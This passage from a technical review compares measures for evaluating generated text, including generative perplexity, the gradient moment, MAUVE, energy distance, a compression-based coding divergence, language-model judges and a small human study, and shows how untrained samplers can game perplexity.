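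*Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues, 2026) proposed the gradient moment as a replacement for generative perplexity. When training has converged, the average gradient of a model's log-likelihood is zero on data like its training data, since no small change to the parameters would improve the fit. Text from a different distribution usually gives a nonzero average. Franca and Tong compute the average gradient under GPT-2 for real and for generated text, and take the squared difference.

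For the on/off machine, a scorer whose only parameter is the probability of staying, set to 0.9, has an average gradient per transition of f/0.9 − (1 − f)/0.1, where f is the share of generated transitions that stay. This is 0 for the true process, −1.11 for the fitted model and +1.11 for the generator that always prints "on". That generator's gradient moment is therefore as far from 0 as the fitted model's, although it had the best generative perplexity. The measure detects only differences that change the average gradient of some scorer parameter, so a generator that always repeats one log with the right number of switches would still score 0.

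Energy distance compares the typical distance between real and generated texts with the typical distances within each set. Franca and Tong computed it from hand-built features that describe a text's structure and the people, places and other entities in it.

Their own measure, the Jeffreys coding divergence, uses data compression. They fit one compressor to 512 real texts and another to 512 generated texts. They estimate the forward divergence as the extra bits the second compressor uses on new real texts compared with the first, and the reverse divergence as the extra bits the first uses on new generated texts compared with the second. The score is the average of the two, in bits per byte.

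The table shows seven of the trained models on OpenWebText. Lower is better except for MAUVE.

| Source | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Gradient moment | Energy distance | Coding divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 0.925 | 6.1 | 0.411 | 0.113 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.896 | 1.7 | 0.433 | 0.080 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 0.871 | 9.6 | 0.393 | 0.136 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.862 | 7.6 | 0.859 | 0.115 |
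| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.827 | 10.7 | 0.810 | 0.117 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.818 | 9.9 | 0.213 | 0.179 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.307 | 19.3 | 2.393 | 0.456 |
| Mirror sampler | 40.8 | 0.006 | 72.9 | 11.191 | 0.479 |
| Phrase sampler | 60.7 | 0.010 | 116.1 | 8.667 | 0.884 |
| Periodic sampler | 19.6 | 0.004 | 54.5 | 28.601 | 3.972 |
| Independent sampler | 99.9 | 0.004 | 286.8 | 84.266 | 4.783 |

All four measures rank the untrained samplers below every trained model. The coding divergence separates the mirror sampler from CoBit-M only narrowly (0.479 against 0.456), probably because its compression programs use at most the previous 20 bits, or two and a half characters. Over that span, a random string of common words looks a lot like English. Two other distances in the same benchmark, a maximum mean discrepancy on short character sequences and a Fréchet distance on GPT-2 features, rank the untrained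 mirror sampler ahead of CoBit-M.

The measures disagree much more about the trained models. The autoregressive baseline has the best MAUVE score, and Plaid has the best gradient moment and coding divergence. LangFlow has the best energy distance but ranks ninth of 12 on coding divergence.

CoBit-M, the trained model with the lowest generative perplexity, matches real text poorly. Its texts share far more word sequences with each other than real texts do, and a sample printed in the paper repeats the same block of news headlines. More sampling steps lowered its perplexity but increased its energy distance from real text.

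Measuring the coding divergence separately in each direction can show what is wrong with a model. ELF-M's divergence is only 0.050 extra bits per byte in the reverse direction but 0.181 in the forward one, which suggests that its texts are realistic but cover only part of the variety in real text. Plaid's two figures are nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.085.

### Language models and people as judges

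Franca and Tong also had four language models choose the better of two anonymous texts, with each pair shown in both orders, over 16,560 comparisons. They converted the results to Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the ratings from three of the four judges, every untrained sampler was below every trained model. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, returned a tie in 93% of its comparisons, mostly by labelling both texts bad, so its ratings are close to meaningless.

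Nine people compared text from the trained models and real text, reading the first 35 words of each sample. After Franca and Tong removed four flagged entries, 300 comparisons remained. The table shows the human ratings beside those of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the judge with the fewest ties. Only the order within each column is comparable.

| Source | Nemotron rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 2,553 | 1,555 |
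| Plaid | 2,026 | 1,594 |
| ELF-M | 1,817 | 1,628 |
| CoBit-M | 1,691 | 1,459 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 1,681 | 1,511 |
| LangFlow | 1,527 | 1,552 |
| MDLM | 1,505 | 1,406 |

The two sets of ratings have a rank correlation of 0.67. Plaid and ELF-M are at the top of the generated texts in both, but the two sets differ on CoBit-M. People also rated ELF-M and Plaid above real text. This reflects the small size of the study more than the quality of the models, because each source appeared in only about 46 comparisons and chance alone could move a rating by some 50 points.

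The human study also used extracts of only 35 words, or about 47 tokens. At that length, 21% of samples from the leak example would have failed, compared with 99% at the full 1,024 tokens. Nemotron's scores for the full texts showed a far larger gap between real and generated writing than the human study did. The study is therefore evidence about local fluency and can't confirm Nemotron's scores for longer text.

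Among the 12 trained models, generative perplexity agrees closely with Nemotron's ratings (rank correlation 0.90). This is the best evidence in its favor, since it suggests that perplexity is a fair guide to fluency when nobody is trying to exploit it. But both methods score each text without regard to the rest of the set, so they share the weakness that Amin and colleagues describe. A generator that produces only the text a judge rates highest will get the highest rating, whether the judge is a model or a person.

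Amin and colleagues address this by giving a language-model judge eight texts from one generator at a time. The judge scores each text's quality and sorts the eight into groups with meaningfully different content. A formula turns the groups into a diversity score from 0, when all eight texts fall in one group, to 10, when each has its own group. A generator that can produce only two different texts scores at most 3.3.

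Samples from MDLM, a diffusion model from 2024, had a perplexity of 41 in 64 steps at a temperature of 0.9 with lower-precision random numbers, compared with 107 in 1,024 steps under its standard settings. Coarse random numbers make rare tokens even rarer, an effect that NVIDIA compares to lowering the temperature and says led to unfair comparisons in earlier work. The judge also favored the new settings. At 16 steps, quality rose from 3.85 to 4.36 and diversity from 6.00 to 7.57, even though word entropy fell from 5.79 to 5.35.

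In another case, lower perplexity did not mean better text. MDLM's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times that of DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to generate in few steps, in eight comparisons. The judge rated MDLM higher on quality in seven of them and tied the two models in the eighth, and it rated MDLM higher on diversity in all eight. DiDi-Instruct's texts often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences.

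Amin and colleagues did not check these quality scores against a panel of people. Groups of eight are also too small to detect anything but a severe loss of variety. If a generator chose at random among 1,000 stored texts, a group of eight would contain a repeat less than 3% of the time.

### Testing the recommended measures

The first version of *Hacking Generative Perplexity* recommended measuring the distance between generated and real text. The October revision recommends a larger set in two parts:

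1. For quality, use ratings from a language-model judge, together with word entropy and position-wise entropy. Position-wise entropy measures how much the token at each position varies from one text to another, and it is zero if all the texts are identical.
2. For agreement with real text, use the gradient moment, MAUVE, energy distance and the coding divergence.

If a benchmark still requires generative perplexity, Franca and Tong suggest dividing it by the exponential of the position-wise entropy. This removes the periodic sampler's advantage, but the corrected score is as easy to exploit as the original. The mirror sampler beats every trained diffusion model on it, because copying half of each text leaves the variation at each position unchanged.

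The second part is stronger, but its results depend on the encoder, the network that turns texts into vectors. Franca and Tong combined five encoders with four distance measures. For a given encoder, the four distances ranked the models almost identically (average rank correlation 0.97), but changing the encoder moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. Reporting four distances on the same GPT-2 features therefore adds little to reporting one.

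Kornhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own distance, SOL, which uses the network's internal state at every token of a text. MAUVE normally uses only the state at the last token and largely misses changes near the beginning. They compared both measures with human rankings of eight combinations of GPT-2 model and decoding rule. With GPT-2 Large as the encoder, the rank correlations for how human the text seemed were 0.857 for MAUVE and 0.881 for SOL. With only eight systems, that difference is equivalent to swapping two neighbors in the ranking. Replacing the encoder with Dream, a newer model that reads text in both directions, raised SOL's correlation to 0.952.

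The number of texts also affects the scores. Every trained model had a higher MAUVE score with 128 texts than with 1,024, and on OpenWebText one model fell from fourth place to eighth as the number grew. Franca and Tong's table also lacks a baseline for sampling error. Its row for real text shows a perfect score on every distance, as it would if a set were compared with itself. Kornhardt and colleagues compared two separate sets of real web texts and got a distance of 2.07, against 18.97 for the best trained model.

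*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* found that improvements in NLL, generative perplexity or MAUVE don't guarantee that a sampler is correct. It replaced the trained network with exact predictions for a known Markov chain, so that any remaining error came from the sampler. Samplers with few steps still produced the wrong distribution.

Like most two-sample checks, the recommended measures would not detect a generator that returned training texts at random, so an evaluator would have to search the training set for the generated passages.
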